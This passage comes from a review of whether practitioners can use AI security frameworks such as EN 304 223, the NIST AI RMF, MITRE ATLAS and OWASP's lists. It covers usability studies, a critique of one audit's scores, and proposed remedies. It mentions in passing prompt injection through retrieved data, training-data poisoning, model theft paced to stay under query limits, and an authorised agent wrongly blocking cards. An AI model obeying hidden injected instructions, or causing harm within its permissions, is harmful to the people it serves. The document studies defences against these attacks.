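The task was easier than it sounds, because a participant who accepted all 96 of the tool's threats would have identified every threat the experts found, along with 52 others. The paper notes that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but it does not report how well they did so. Discarding them may be the hardest part for a small team. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the seven participants would have done with the catalogues alone.

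The participants' ratings of the tool averaged 62 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Von der Assen and colleagues call this acceptable, though it is a little below the usually cited average of about 68. The lawyer in the group gave the lowest score, 45.

The same paper describes a case closer to everyday practice. A legal advisory company wanted a language model to draft its objection letters, and a cloud architect used the tool to plan the project. The architect had never used the OWASP AI Exchange but chose it over the other catalogues because of OWASP's other work. This suggests that a publisher's reputation may matter as much as a document's content when people choose a framework.

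The architect then narrowed down the suggestions. The tool proposed six threats to the confidentiality of customer data, which was the company's main concern. Three of them arise only during model training, which the company did not plan to do. Of the remaining three, theft from the existing customer database was already familiar. For the other two, the measures included removing personal details before the text reached the model and having a person check each letter. The architect worked out what applied and chose suitable measures, which is roughly how a framework's publisher would hope people use it. But this was one case, run by the tool's makers, and nobody had yet put the resulting plan into practice.

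*sAIfe* (Messas, 2024), a master's thesis, tried a shorter procedure on 12 people, most of them software developers at a large multinational company. The procedure combines threats and remedies from academic papers and from lists by OWASP, NIST and others. After watching a ten-minute video, the participants drew a diagram of an existing ML application and analysed one part of it. Most finished in about 15 minutes and found the procedure easy. They mostly rated the threats and remedies it suggested as good or very good.

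These ratings don't show whether the analyses were correct. The developers also handed in their work, which Messas could have had experts mark, but the thesis reports only the questionnaire. The procedure may also require little judgement. When Messas applied it to the same application, the resulting list included every available remedy for the server, the database and the model.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, compared ThreatFinderAI with two other methods at a small German company whose system uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. The researchers did the threat modelling themselves. Seven of the company's developers then read their report and rated the methods, preferring ThreatFinderAI. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so reading about threats to their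 own system evidently taught at least one developer something. But as the researchers acknowledge, the developers had not tried any of the methods. Three of the paper's co-authors work for the company.

The researchers' own analysis is more worrying. They checked the three methods against OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to the system. One method identified three of the nine, and the other two identified four each. None identified risks from suppliers' components or from giving a model too much power to act. Specialists had applied the methods, so inexperience can't explain the gaps. A developer who follows one of these methods faithfully could therefore miss more than half of the relevant risks on a well-known list.

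### The main frameworks have hardly any tests

None of these studies gave practitioners any of the following documents and measured what they did with it: EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27090, NIST's AI RMF, its Cyber AI Profile, the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, or OWASP's top-ten lists. Participants saw MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange only through software that had already selected the entries. Companies and standards bodies may have run tests without publishing them, and EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 are still new, but there is little published evidence that practitioners can use any of these documents. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues similarly report few evaluations of AI threat-modelling methods in real companies.

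*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) studied the AI RMF by having language models, rather than people, play the roles of practitioners applying it under difficult conditions. Reducing risk proved harder than improving governance, and some of the activity looked like governance but added nothing of value. Such a simulation can suggest where human readers might get stuck. But it is weak evidence about how an engineer would do when opening the document for the first time, because language models have probably absorbed much of NIST's text and the commentary on it, and they have no other work competing for their time.

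Classroom studies don't show whether practitioners can apply a framework either. Kakkad and colleagues gave students hacking exercises that let them poison a model's training data. This may be a good way to learn about the attack, but the students did not have to work from a framework.

The next table places each study on the four levels of understanding: restating a provision, judging whether it applies, choosing and carrying out a suitable action, and making the system safer.

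| Study | Level it comes closest to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fazelnia and colleagues | Choosing an action | Participants listed defences but did not select or build any |
| Rajbahadur and colleagues, interviews | None | Participants never saw the document |
| Rajbahadur and colleagues, company trial | Restating | No independent check of the matches |
| Digregorio and colleagues | Restating, for a short security claim | Comfort ratings and concerns, no direct questions about meaning |
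| von der Assen and colleagues | Telling what applies; choosing an action at the legal company | No count of irrelevant threats that participants kept |
| Messas | Choosing an action | Only participants' own ratings |
| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, developers | None | Participants judged a report by others |
| *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* | None | No human readers |

No study asked participants to work out which duties belonged to their own organisation. This is a serious omission because the role definitions are among the most confusing parts of EN 304 223. The studies also did not test whether systems became harder to attack after their builders used a framework.

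### Evidence from general software security

Researchers have studied conventional threat modelling for longer. Its best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six classes, such as tampering with data or pretending to be somebody else. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise two studies of STRIDE. In 2015, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen found that analysts took a relatively long time to apply it and tended to overlook threats. In 2025, Mbaka and colleagues found that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful for judging whether a STRIDE analysis was complete than diagrams of how data moves through the system.

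The first finding probably carries over to machine learning. If people miss threats to ordinary software even with a structured method, they are unlikely to do better with attacks that many have never heard of. A framework that lists the attacks, as ATLAS does, may help more than one that asks readers to think of them.

Messas found STRIDE-AI, a version of STRIDE for machine learning, hard to apply to a particular system. All six classes of threat applied to the model, so they did not help narrow the analysis. The hardest step was describing how each threat could arise in that system, because the instructions gave only one generic example per threat. Messas was comparing STRIDE-AI with his own rival procedure, which may have influenced his assessment, but this difficulty is common when applying a general checklist to a particular system.

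The second finding is relevant to tools that begin with a diagram. The pharmacist who tried ThreatFinderAI struggled to identify the parts of the system, and one of the data scientists disliked the diagram editor. A plain description of each attack next to the drawing might have helped them, though nobody has tested this for ML systems.

Neither finding is much evidence about whether practitioners can apply standards such as EN 304 223. STRIDE gives analysts a procedure for finding threats, but a reader of the standard also has to distinguish "shall" from "should", decide whether their employer is a Developer, and judge how much protection is proportionate. Studies of STRIDE don't test these skills, so ETSI would have to test them with readers of the standard.

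## What do experts find when they examine the frameworks line by line?

Having specialists read a framework closely is much easier than recruiting practitioners and testing it on them. Specialists can spot vague terms and missing steps, but they can only predict whether these will trouble other readers. Some specialists who have published assessments also have their own framework or product to promote.

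### An audit of three frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), an audit of NIST's AI RMF and two shorter documents that ran from May 2023 to May 2024. The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helps organisations reduce the risks that AI poses to people's data rights. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), from an expert group set up by the European Commission, is a self-assessment checklist for organisations that covers human oversight and fairness as well as security.

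Five researchers, with 8 to 27 years of experience each, read the documents line by line. They recorded every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, then compared notes and discarded the concerns they could not agree on. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

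The researchers sorted the concerns by root cause:

- A data vulnerability could expose sensitive information. The ICO toolkit, for example, suggests mapping how data moves through a system but doesn't require it.
- An under-defined process lacks instructions that an organisation needs to carry it out securely.
- An ambiguous specification is open to several readings, such as "acceptable limits" in the NIST material, which has no definition.
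- An unenforceable control cannot be enforced as written. One example is "regular tracking" with no frequency or method.

Four outside experts then checked a subset of the concerns, chosen mainly from the most serious. The paper calls them industry experts, though it lists one as working only in academia. Each expert marked a concern as confirmed if they had encountered it at work, plausible if they thought it could happen elsewhere, or rejected. A concern needed the support of three of the four, and the researchers dropped 12 as a result. The experts took about 65 minutes on average.

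One of these concerned the ICO toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer. The researchers had thought it too vague to enforce, but the experts pointed out that an organisation can document the consultation. Even experienced readers can therefore wrongly conclude that an instruction is unworkable.

### What the scores measure

The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Multiplying the two gives a risk score of up to 20. They used these ratings to calculate four indices:

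- The Risk Severity Index (RSI) is the average risk score.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) is one root cause's share of the total risk score.
- The Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its RCVS and adds up the results.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) is the share of concerns that count as high or extremely high risk.

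The last row of the table recalculates the CSGP from the risk levels that the paper reports for each framework.

| Measure | AI RMF | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns found | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| RSI | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Average RCVS | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| CSGP, as published | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| CSGP, recalculated | 63% | 61% | 63% |

The RSI roughly measures what its name suggests, though it depends on the researchers' own estimates of probability and harm. The other three indices do not measure what the paper claims they do.

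The average RCVS does not measure how secure a framework is. The shares of the root causes add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. Concerns in the AI RMF and the ICO toolkit fall under all four causes, which gives an average of 0.25 for each, while concerns in ALTAI fall under three, which gives 0.33. The paper nevertheless treats ALTAI's higher average as a finding about its weaknesses.

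The AVPI mostly measures how far a framework's concerns cluster under one root cause, although it is meant to measure how exposed a system is to attack. ALTAI scores highest, at 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes. The sum of the squared shares of its three root causes, (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)², is also 0.51. A framework with a single trivial flaw would get the maximum score of 1, while one with a thousand flaws spread evenly over four causes would get about 0.25.

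The CSGP has the most misleading description. It is the number of serious concerns divided by the number of all concerns, and it doesn't measure whether anybody has addressed them. Yet according to the paper's abstract, the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed". If NIST resolved only the 24 less serious concerns, the AI RMF's score would worsen from 69% to 100%.

The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts. The paper rates 49 of the AI RMF's 78 concerns as high or extremely high, which is 63%. The difference may arise because the index uses numerical cut-offs while the counts use a risk matrix. The three frameworks are almost identical on the counts, so the counts don't support the ranking.

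The paper also has more obvious mistakes. One table swaps the numbers of concerns for the AI RMF and ALTAI. The discussion gives ALTAI an RCVS of 8.50 and an AVPI of 4.23, although neither index can exceed 1, and lowers the AI RMF's gap to 56.41%.

A more basic problem is that none of the three documents is a technical security standard. The paper acknowledges this for the ICO toolkit and ALTAI, and does not say that any of the three fails at its original purpose. It argues that organisations use them as security guides anyway, which would be a good reason to examine them. But many of the concerns, such as the toolkit's vague wording on measures against bias, have little to do with attackers. One of the paper's examples is Amazon's recruiting tool, which undervalued female applicants though nobody had attacked it.

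The audit also has no baseline, so its total of 136 issues does not show that AI frameworks are unusually bad. Its method comes from a 2020 study by Stevens and colleagues, which found a similar number, 148, in three American digital security standards. A longer text also offers more to object to. The paper's table of scores lists the AI RMF Playbook, a much longer companion with suggested actions, so the AI RMF's high count may partly reflect the Playbook's length.

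The audit's list of vague phrases is more useful than its scores, because a drafter could define "acceptable limits" or specify how often to track something without accepting any of the scores. The audit cannot show how many practitioners would misread these phrases. It also ended before ETSI published EN 304 223.

### From a framework to a working defence

Other critics object more to missing instructions than to individual phrases. Bunzel (2025), in *Compliance Made Practical*, considers companies that use ready-made models and want to know which security measures to take and when they have done enough. Bunzel finds that two ISO/IEC technical reports, TR 24028 on trustworthy AI and TR 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, cover risks and remedies thoroughly but lack hands-on guidance. Bunzel reaches the same conclusion about *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* from the EU's cybersecurity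 agency, ENISA, and recommends the OWASP AI Exchange and OWASP's language-model list to fill the gap.

The argument is convincing, but technical reports are meant to inform readers rather than instruct them. Bunzel also wrote before ISO/IEC 27090 came out, so the criticism does not cover that standard.

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls putting frameworks into practice the most pressing challenge for organisations. It argues that organisations that follow NIST's guidance know which risks they face but often struggle to reduce them. It also finds that MITRE ATLAS describes attacks well but lacks countermeasures like those in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences for ordinary computer systems.

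ATLAS does list mitigations, so "lacks" is a little strong, though its brief advice on data poisoning supports the criticism.

CoSAI praises OWASP's language-model list because organisations can act on it immediately. It also finds the list too narrow, since the list covers only one type of system and fits poorly with how large companies manage risk. However, a list that tried to cover everything would be harder to act on.

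To illustrate the gap, CoSAI contrasts "establish AI governance" with "implement gradient masking" and says that security teams have to improvise everything in between. Gradient masking hides the mathematical signal that attackers use to find harmful changes to an input. It is a poor example, because researchers have repeatedly bypassed defences of this kind. A team could follow such an instruction exactly and gain very little, so more specific instructions help only if the measure works.

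CoSAI presents these points as observations and did not test them on users, but they agree with what many respondents to the UK's consultation asked for. The paper also says that enterprises "urgently need AI security products". Most of its contributors work for technology and security companies, including Cisco, Trend Micro and Google, so that claim deserves the same caution as any supplier's advice.

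### Critics with frameworks of their own

Two comparisons each introduce a new framework and find gaps in every framework except that one. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack catalogue, OWASP's lists and a group of industry frameworks on seven features. ATLAS gets one "yes", two "partial" and four "no" ratings. The NIST catalogue gets one "yes" and six "partial" ratings. Cisco's framework gets "yes" for all seven.

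The seven features closely follow the design principles of Cisco's own framework, so the result was almost certain from the start. One feature is "content safety", meaning coverage of harmful or toxic material. ATLAS, which MITRE built to describe attacks, gets a "no" for this. More surprisingly, the NIST catalogue gets only "partial" for AI security, which is its entire subject. The ratings will also age quickly. For example, NIST's catalogue gets "partial" for systems with several agents or tools, but its November 2026 draft successor concentrates on agents.

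Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, list one main limitation for each framework. They call the AI RMF "non-prescriptive", note that ATLAS has no assessment steps, and object that OWASP's list covers only language models. They list no limitation for their own method, which they say "unifies all above", although they acknowledge elsewhere that they have validated it on only one chatbot. It shares its name with the older STRIDE-AI that Messas found hard to apply, so anyone searching for one may find the other.

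The individual criticisms are mostly correct. For example, the AI RMF is non-prescriptive, because NIST wrote it as a voluntary framework for organisations of every kind. These criticisms can help a reader choose a framework, but they don't show that anybody needs a new one. Chang and colleagues complain of a "fragmented landscape" and respond with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, each with its own labels. Five months earlier, a paper from a CoSAI workstream co-led by a Cisco employee had called for frameworks to converge instead of multiplying.

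### What does "AI security" mean?

Some of the disagreement over coverage comes from different meanings of "AI security". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda led by RAND and the security company Irregular, explain that the term once meant mainly adversarial machine learning. It now also covers protecting model parameters from theft, judging whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that might act maliciously. Some people also use it for AI's role in national security strategy. A document on "AI security" could therefore contain little that helps an engineer protect a fraud detector.

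The boundary between AI security and "AI safety" is also unclear. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that technical and policy communities often use the terms interchangeably, and proposes using "security" only for defence against deliberate attack. By this definition, the recruiting tool's bias was a safety problem and should not have counted in a security audit. CoSAI similarly excludes bias and harmful content from its work. Cisco deliberately combines safety and security, which is why it marks ATLAS down in its comparison for leaving out harmful content.

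Misuse is harder to classify. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor separates accidents, attacks on AI systems and intentional misuse, but argues that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to answer the request. The same harmful answer could therefore count as a security incident at one company and not at another, depending on the rules each set for its model.

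According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Suppose the bank gave an agent permission to block cards and it wrongly blocked a thousand of them. Nobody broke in and the agent stayed within its permissions, so the security team might not report anything. NIST now plans to revise its incident guidance. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction.

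Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues that Chinese technical writing should distinguish the two before analysing how they interact, since they call for different analysis and evidence. The German word *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings, which matters for a European Standard because national bodies adopt it and may translate it.

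Gekker and colleagues asked experts from government, industry and civil society to rank possible projects. A standard taxonomy came ninth for cost-effectiveness and technical standards came seventh, but neither reached the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought that shared terms would be a fairly cost-effective improvement but that the lack of them wasn't the field's main problem. The ranking comes from only 14 people at the workshop and seven others who judged difficulty. Irregular discloses that it sells testing and auditing services that could benefit from new standards.

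### When "AI" becomes "super intelligence"

The US government has made the vocabulary harder for newcomers by ordering its agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". The order covers new reports, websites and policy documents but not the text of laws, according to the copy in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that in the technology industry, superintelligence normally means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human ability. In federal documents, however, the term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters, because the order kept the old legal definition of AI.

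Agencies have not applied the change consistently. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", so a company that works with both the federal and California governments will see both terms.

The new term does not change what any framework recommends, but it could lead a practitioner to choose the wrong document. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened, but somebody searching NIST's website for "AI" might miss the control overlays for "Super Intelligence Systems", or find them and assume they do not apply to an ordinary fraud model. NIST's AI centre has also changed its name, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,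 and a newcomer could take these for two organisations.

Even the term "AI system" has no fixed meaning. According to Mondaq, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile uses it to include organisations that incorporate AI, so it could refer to a bank's fraud model or to the whole bank. NIST keeps the term broad on purpose, but *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent taxonomy among the main themes of NIST's workshop on the profile.

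### Are readers supposed to combine the documents?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the documents serve different purposes. NIST (2026) listed its own resources in workshop slides in January, including the AI RMF, AI 100-2 and Dioptra, which is software for testing AI systems. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the profile brings AI into an existing cybersecurity programme without replacing the other frameworks.

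This answers many of the criticisms. It makes little sense to fault a catalogue of attacks for having no governance process, or a management framework for not explaining how to inspect training data. Publishers can also update separate documents at different speeds.

Specialists already combine documents. The Technology Policy Institute reports that the submissions to NIST on securing agents cited the AI RMF, ATLAS, OWASP's work and at least three NIST special publications. But many of the submitting organisations employ people whose job is to know such documents.

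Everyone else has the added task of combining the frameworks. At the bank, an employee worried about tampered fraud labels would find the relevant material under AML.T0020 in ATLAS, 5.2.1-4.1 in EN 304 223, DSP-21 in the AI Controls Matrix and ID.AM-07 in the Cyber AI Profile. The first describes an attack, the second states a duty, the third sets a control objective and the fourth is an outcome about keeping an inventory. The employee has to understand how these fit together, which no single document explains. CoSAI writes that teams waste time "reconciling terminology", but the terms often differ because the documents describe different parts of the problem, so a glossary would not be enough.

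The team also has 425 items to work through before it opens a catalogue of attacks: 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 247 control objectives in the matrix and 106 outcomes in the profile. If one person spent ten minutes on each, deciding whether it applies and writing down why, the work would take about 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Many items overlap, so it could take less time, but somebody has to find the overlaps. The team would have to repeat some of this work whenever a publisher revised its document.

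A large company can divide the reading among the groups CoSAI describes for leadership, engineering, operations, compliance and security testing, and each could start with the document closest to its work. In a start-up of a dozen people, one or two employees would have to do all the reading alongside their other duties. They would probably do better to begin with one set of requirements and one catalogue of attacks, and consult the rest when a customer or regulator asks. They would miss some things, such as the matrix's more detailed measures against data poisoning.

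## What has been tried to make the frameworks easier to use?

Publishers and researchers have responded to complaints about the frameworks with guides, templates, diagrams and software, but hardly anyone has tested whether these help. Apart from the threat-modelling tools that researchers tried on small groups, only one of the remedies in the table has published measurements. These cover how the scores behave and how closely two assessors agree, so they give little evidence of whether practitioners understand the frameworks better.

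| Remedy | Difficulty it addresses | Status | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation guide | Provisions rarely explain how to comply | Published May 2025 | None known |
| Guidelines by role | Readers can't tell which advice is for them | Published June 2026 | None known |
| Security section in model cards and datasheets | Teams leave security out of the documents they already write | Proposed 2025 | None known |
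| Layered diagrams | Attacks cross several steps of the work | Published 2025 | None known |
| Executable rules | Assessors interpret the same evidence differently | Research prototype, October 2026 | Five projects, with two assessors compared on two of them |
| Language models as interpreters | The documents are long and readers have little time | Draft guidance, August 2026 | None known |
| Conformity assessment | It is unclear what counts as compliance | In development in January 2026 | None known |

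### ETSI's implementation guide

ETSI promised a practical guide with case studies for small and medium-sized enterprises and others when it announced its security requirements for AI in April 2025. It published the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in May as TR 104 128. The guide is 74 pages long, more than four times the length of EN 304 223, the standard it now accompanies.

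The guide takes the provisions one at a time. For each, it gives the original wording, the risk behind it, example measures and a reading list. The examples follow four scenarios:

- An organisation builds a chatbot on another company's language model. It could be a large enterprise, a small retailer, a hospital or a local council.
- A mid-size software company trains an open-access model further to detect fraudulent payments.
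- A technology company develops a new language model that also handles sound and images, and sells access to it.
- A small organisation develops or adapts an open-access language model. Examples include a law firm that combines one with its casework and a rural development organisation that advises farmers.

Provision 5.2.4-2, on documenting public training data, is an example of what this adds. ETSI advises Developers to record how they processed the data, whether they used it for original training or fine-tuning, and what they did to detect poisoning. The next table shows how this advice varies, along with the advice on sub-provision 5.2.4-2.1, which recommends recording sources and dates.

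| Scenario | Origin and use of the data (5.2.4-2) | Source and date (5.2.4-2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Document public data that the chatbot looks up while answering | Log web addresses and times |
| Fraud detection | Log the origin of the data and each preprocessing step | Record web addresses and dates; for commercial datasets, add the supplier's contact details and a link to the documentation |
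| New language model | Keep an audit trail for every dataset from a public repository, including validation checks | Also record the collection software and any poisoning risks found |
| Open-access model | Make contributors submit details of their data and any manual filtering | Use a template that makes the web address and time compulsory |

An engineer at the bank could turn the fraud row into a spreadsheet in an afternoon. But ETSI doesn't show a completed record for this provision, so the engineer would still have to guess how much detail is enough. The guide helps even less against an insider who changes fraud labels. ETSI lists insider abuse as a risk, but none of its examples here requires a log of who changed a label.

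The provision covers training data, but the chatbot row also includes data that the chatbot looks up while answering. Recording that data is sensible because an attacker can hide instructions there too, but a reader could easily mistake this for a requirement of the standard.

Elsewhere, the guide clarifies points that the provisions leave open. ETSI explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones. It marks the provision on releasing hashes as "not applicable" to the chatbot, so a retailer knows it can skip that provision. For small teams, it suggests simpler versions of several measures, such as using code reviews and mentoring as training, or describing risk assessments on a wiki page instead of adopting a formal risk framework.

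The best examples follow one decision through several provisions. In the fraud scenario, the company finds a model on a public website that raises fewer false alarms than any other but has no documentation. The company compares the model with the alternatives and records why it chose this one. It then scans the model file for malicious code, tests the model against attacks and first uses it only on low-risk cases. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing. Few companies could find such people, but the bank could copy the rest of the plan.

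Some of the guide's examples could mislead readers. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. For the chatbot, ETSI suggests either consulting external evaluations or running independent tests. A retailer that only consulted external evaluations would not have rerun them, as the provision requires. The provision takes precedence because a technical report can't change a requirement, but a reader who turned to the guide for a plain explanation might not realise this.

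The guide also repeats the standard's faulty definitions of "training" and "risk assessment". Its list of references uses "CSA" for both the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the Cloud Security Alliance. For role-specific training, ETSI explains the first measure only for the chatbot scenario and tells readers to do something similar in the other three.

The British officials who reviewed the original version for DSIT already knew the provisions, so their reviews can't show how a small retailer would read the guide. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of readers who had the guide with readers who had only the standard.

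### Separate guidelines for each role

ETSI organises its guide by scenario, while the Cloud Security Alliance has separate guidelines to its AI Controls Matrix for each type of provider. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) came out on 22 June, the same day as the guidelines for Application Providers. Separate guidelines should save readers from searching a single document for the relevant advice, but they do not reduce the number of controls to consider, because both sets cover all 18 domains of the matrix.

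The guidelines for different roles also overlap more than their titles suggest. For each control, the Cloud Security Alliance gives advice for all providers, then a section for the particular role. For the first five controls in the Application Provider guidelines, these role-specific sections repeat the shared advice and add only two items, under separate controls. One lists the subjects an audit policy should cover, and the other sets priorities for risk-based audits.

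These five controls are about audits, where the roles may differ least, but the advice on data poisoning has the same fault. The bank needs both sets of guidelines because it also trains a model, so it could read the same paragraph four times if the other set has the same layout. Printing only the differences between roles would make the guidelines much shorter and show readers what is specific to their role.

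### Security questions in documents that teams already write

Practitioners who never open a security framework may still write a model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with nine sections on matters such as intended use, training data and ethical considerations. Security comes up only indirectly, under risks and harms. Appel proposes a tenth section with five parts:

- Risk analysis covers what would attract an attacker, such as sensitive data or the chance to make money, and how many people have access to the model.
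- Training and evaluation data covers where the data came from and whether the team cleaned it or trained the model to resist attacks.
- Model security covers defences applied to the model itself, and whether it carries a watermark to prove its origin.
- Stealing and inference attacks covers limits on queries, analysis of users' behaviour, and ordinary protections such as logins and secure storage.
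- Security testing covers what tests the team carried out and their results.

Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021, serve the same purpose for data. Appel adds four questions to them. Does the dataset's purpose put it at greater risk of attack? Did its makers take measures against attacks? Is there a list of known successful attacks on it? Will it receive security updates?

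This approach avoids several difficulties that readers have with standards. A data scientist filling in the form doesn't have to decide whether the bank is a Developer or distinguish "shall" from "should". The question about attacks on the dataset might also prompt somebody to ask who can change the fraud labels. But people may not know how to answer the questions, and Appel acknowledges that those who write the documents may lack the necessary information, which could lead to incomplete or even false entries.

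A more basic problem is that many teams do not write model cards. Appel cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who analyzed 32,111 cards and found that fewer than half of the models they studied had one. Card writers most often completed the sections on training and citation, while fewer than 20% completed those on risks and limitations or on environmental impact. If they treated a security section like the one on risks, fewer than one model in ten would have it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

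Making the form longer is unlikely to help. In a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners by Aghajani and colleagues, lack of time was the main reason ordinary software was poorly documented. Appel suggests interactive forms to reduce the effort, and prefers them to fully automatic ones, which often introduce errors.

A public security section can also help attackers. A thief can use the service's daily query limit, if the card states it, to work out how quickly to copy the model without getting blocked. The bank could keep that part of the card internal. The maker of an open-weight model has a harder choice, because the companies that download the model need the same information.

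Nobody has tested the proposal, but Appel describes a good way to do so. An organisation would require some of its employees to use the new sections. To measure whether this made systems safer, testers would launch the same attacks on systems documented with and without the sections and compare how often the attacks succeeded. The organisation should choose the employees at random, since teams that volunteered would probably be more careful anyway.

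### Diagrams in layers

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a visual guide to securing ML pipelines that presents the subject in layers instead of as a list of provisions. One layer of such a diagram can show the steps of the work, another the people who do them, and another the threats. A data engineer at the bank could find the step where staff label payments and see which attacks begin there.

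The idea fits practitioners' habit of describing their projects step by step, but there is no direct evidence that such diagrams work better than text. Some people had trouble with diagrams in threat modelling, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because drawing or checking a diagram is harder than reading a finished one.

### Rules that software can execute

Even after reading the documents, two assessors may disagree about how well protected the same system is, and neither may be able to show exactly how they reached their conclusion. To address this, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turned the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS into rules that software can apply.

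A person first scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) by looking at specified files. The software then calculates the strength of each ATLAS mitigation from these scores. A mitigation can have mandatory controls, which are all necessary, and alternative controls, of which one is enough. Its strength is the lower of two scores, that of its weakest mandatory control and that of its strongest alternative.

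Suppose one mitigation against model theft has two mandatory controls at the bank, access control (score 2) and a limit on queries (score 1), and two alternative controls, abuse detection (0) and monitoring (3). The mitigation's strength is min(min(2, 1), max(0, 3)) = 1, so good monitoring can't make up for the weak limit on queries.

Finally, the software rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique gets the worst rating, 3. If the weakest core mitigation has a strength of 1, as at the bank, the rating is 2. Raising the limit on queries to 3 would increase the mitigation's strength to 2, and the rating could fall to 1 if the bank's other mitigations were strong enough. The software links every rating to the files it is based on, so an auditor can follow the whole calculation.

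Huang and colleagues checked the logic of the rules with a program that searches for counterexamples, and it found none in 302 checks. The checks confirmed, for instance, that strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible. They prove that the rules are consistent, but they would not detect mistakes in the decisions people made about which controls each mitigation needs and which mitigations are core.

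The researchers then applied the rules to five open-source AI projects and 54 attack techniques. They could use only 15 of their 62 controls, because the evidence for many of the others is in internal documents that outsiders can't see. For each project, they raised up to eight scores to the maximum on paper and recalculated. An index that adds up the ratings fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique with the worst rating. They also made copies of two projects, added an inventory of software components and an automatic security scan, and rescored the copies.

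These experiments show how the ratings respond to changes in the controls, but not whether a project with a better score is harder to attack. Missing evidence also counts as 0, so a well-protected project can score badly because nobody described its defences. The assessor looks for abuse detection only in the project's readme file, security policy and documentation, so better writing might raise the score without any change to the software.

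Two assessors independently scored the same 15 controls on two projects, using the same instructions and the same list of files. They gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The 60% figure overstates the assessors' agreement about evidence a little, because in nine of the 18 matching cases both had found nothing and given a 0. In the other 21 cases, where at least one had found some evidence, they agreed only nine times. Many disagreements arose when a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that anybody followed it.

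Huang and colleagues think differences of one level are unlikely to affect the results much. This may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0. If a core mitigation depends on the disputed control, that difference can decide whether an attack gets the worst rating. The researchers settle doubtful cases by taking the lower score, which is cautious but could penalise a project for an ambiguous file.

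### Asking a language model

A practitioner with no time to read 72 provisions may well ask a language model what they mean. NIST's draft quick-start guide of August 2026 covers this use of language models. A bank, for example, could describe its system, ask which duties apply, and get an answer specific to that system, which no printed guide can give.

The danger is that the model will misread a provision and give a wrong answer in a confident tone. For example, if someone at the bank asks whether the bank must record the date it collected public data, the model could easily answer "yes", although the standard only recommends doing so.

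A sensible answer from a model can also hide a fault in the text. For example, the model might silently correct the garbled definition of Affected entities and include a customer whose card the bank wrongly blocked. The drafters probably meant this, but the bank would not learn that an assessor could read the definition differently.

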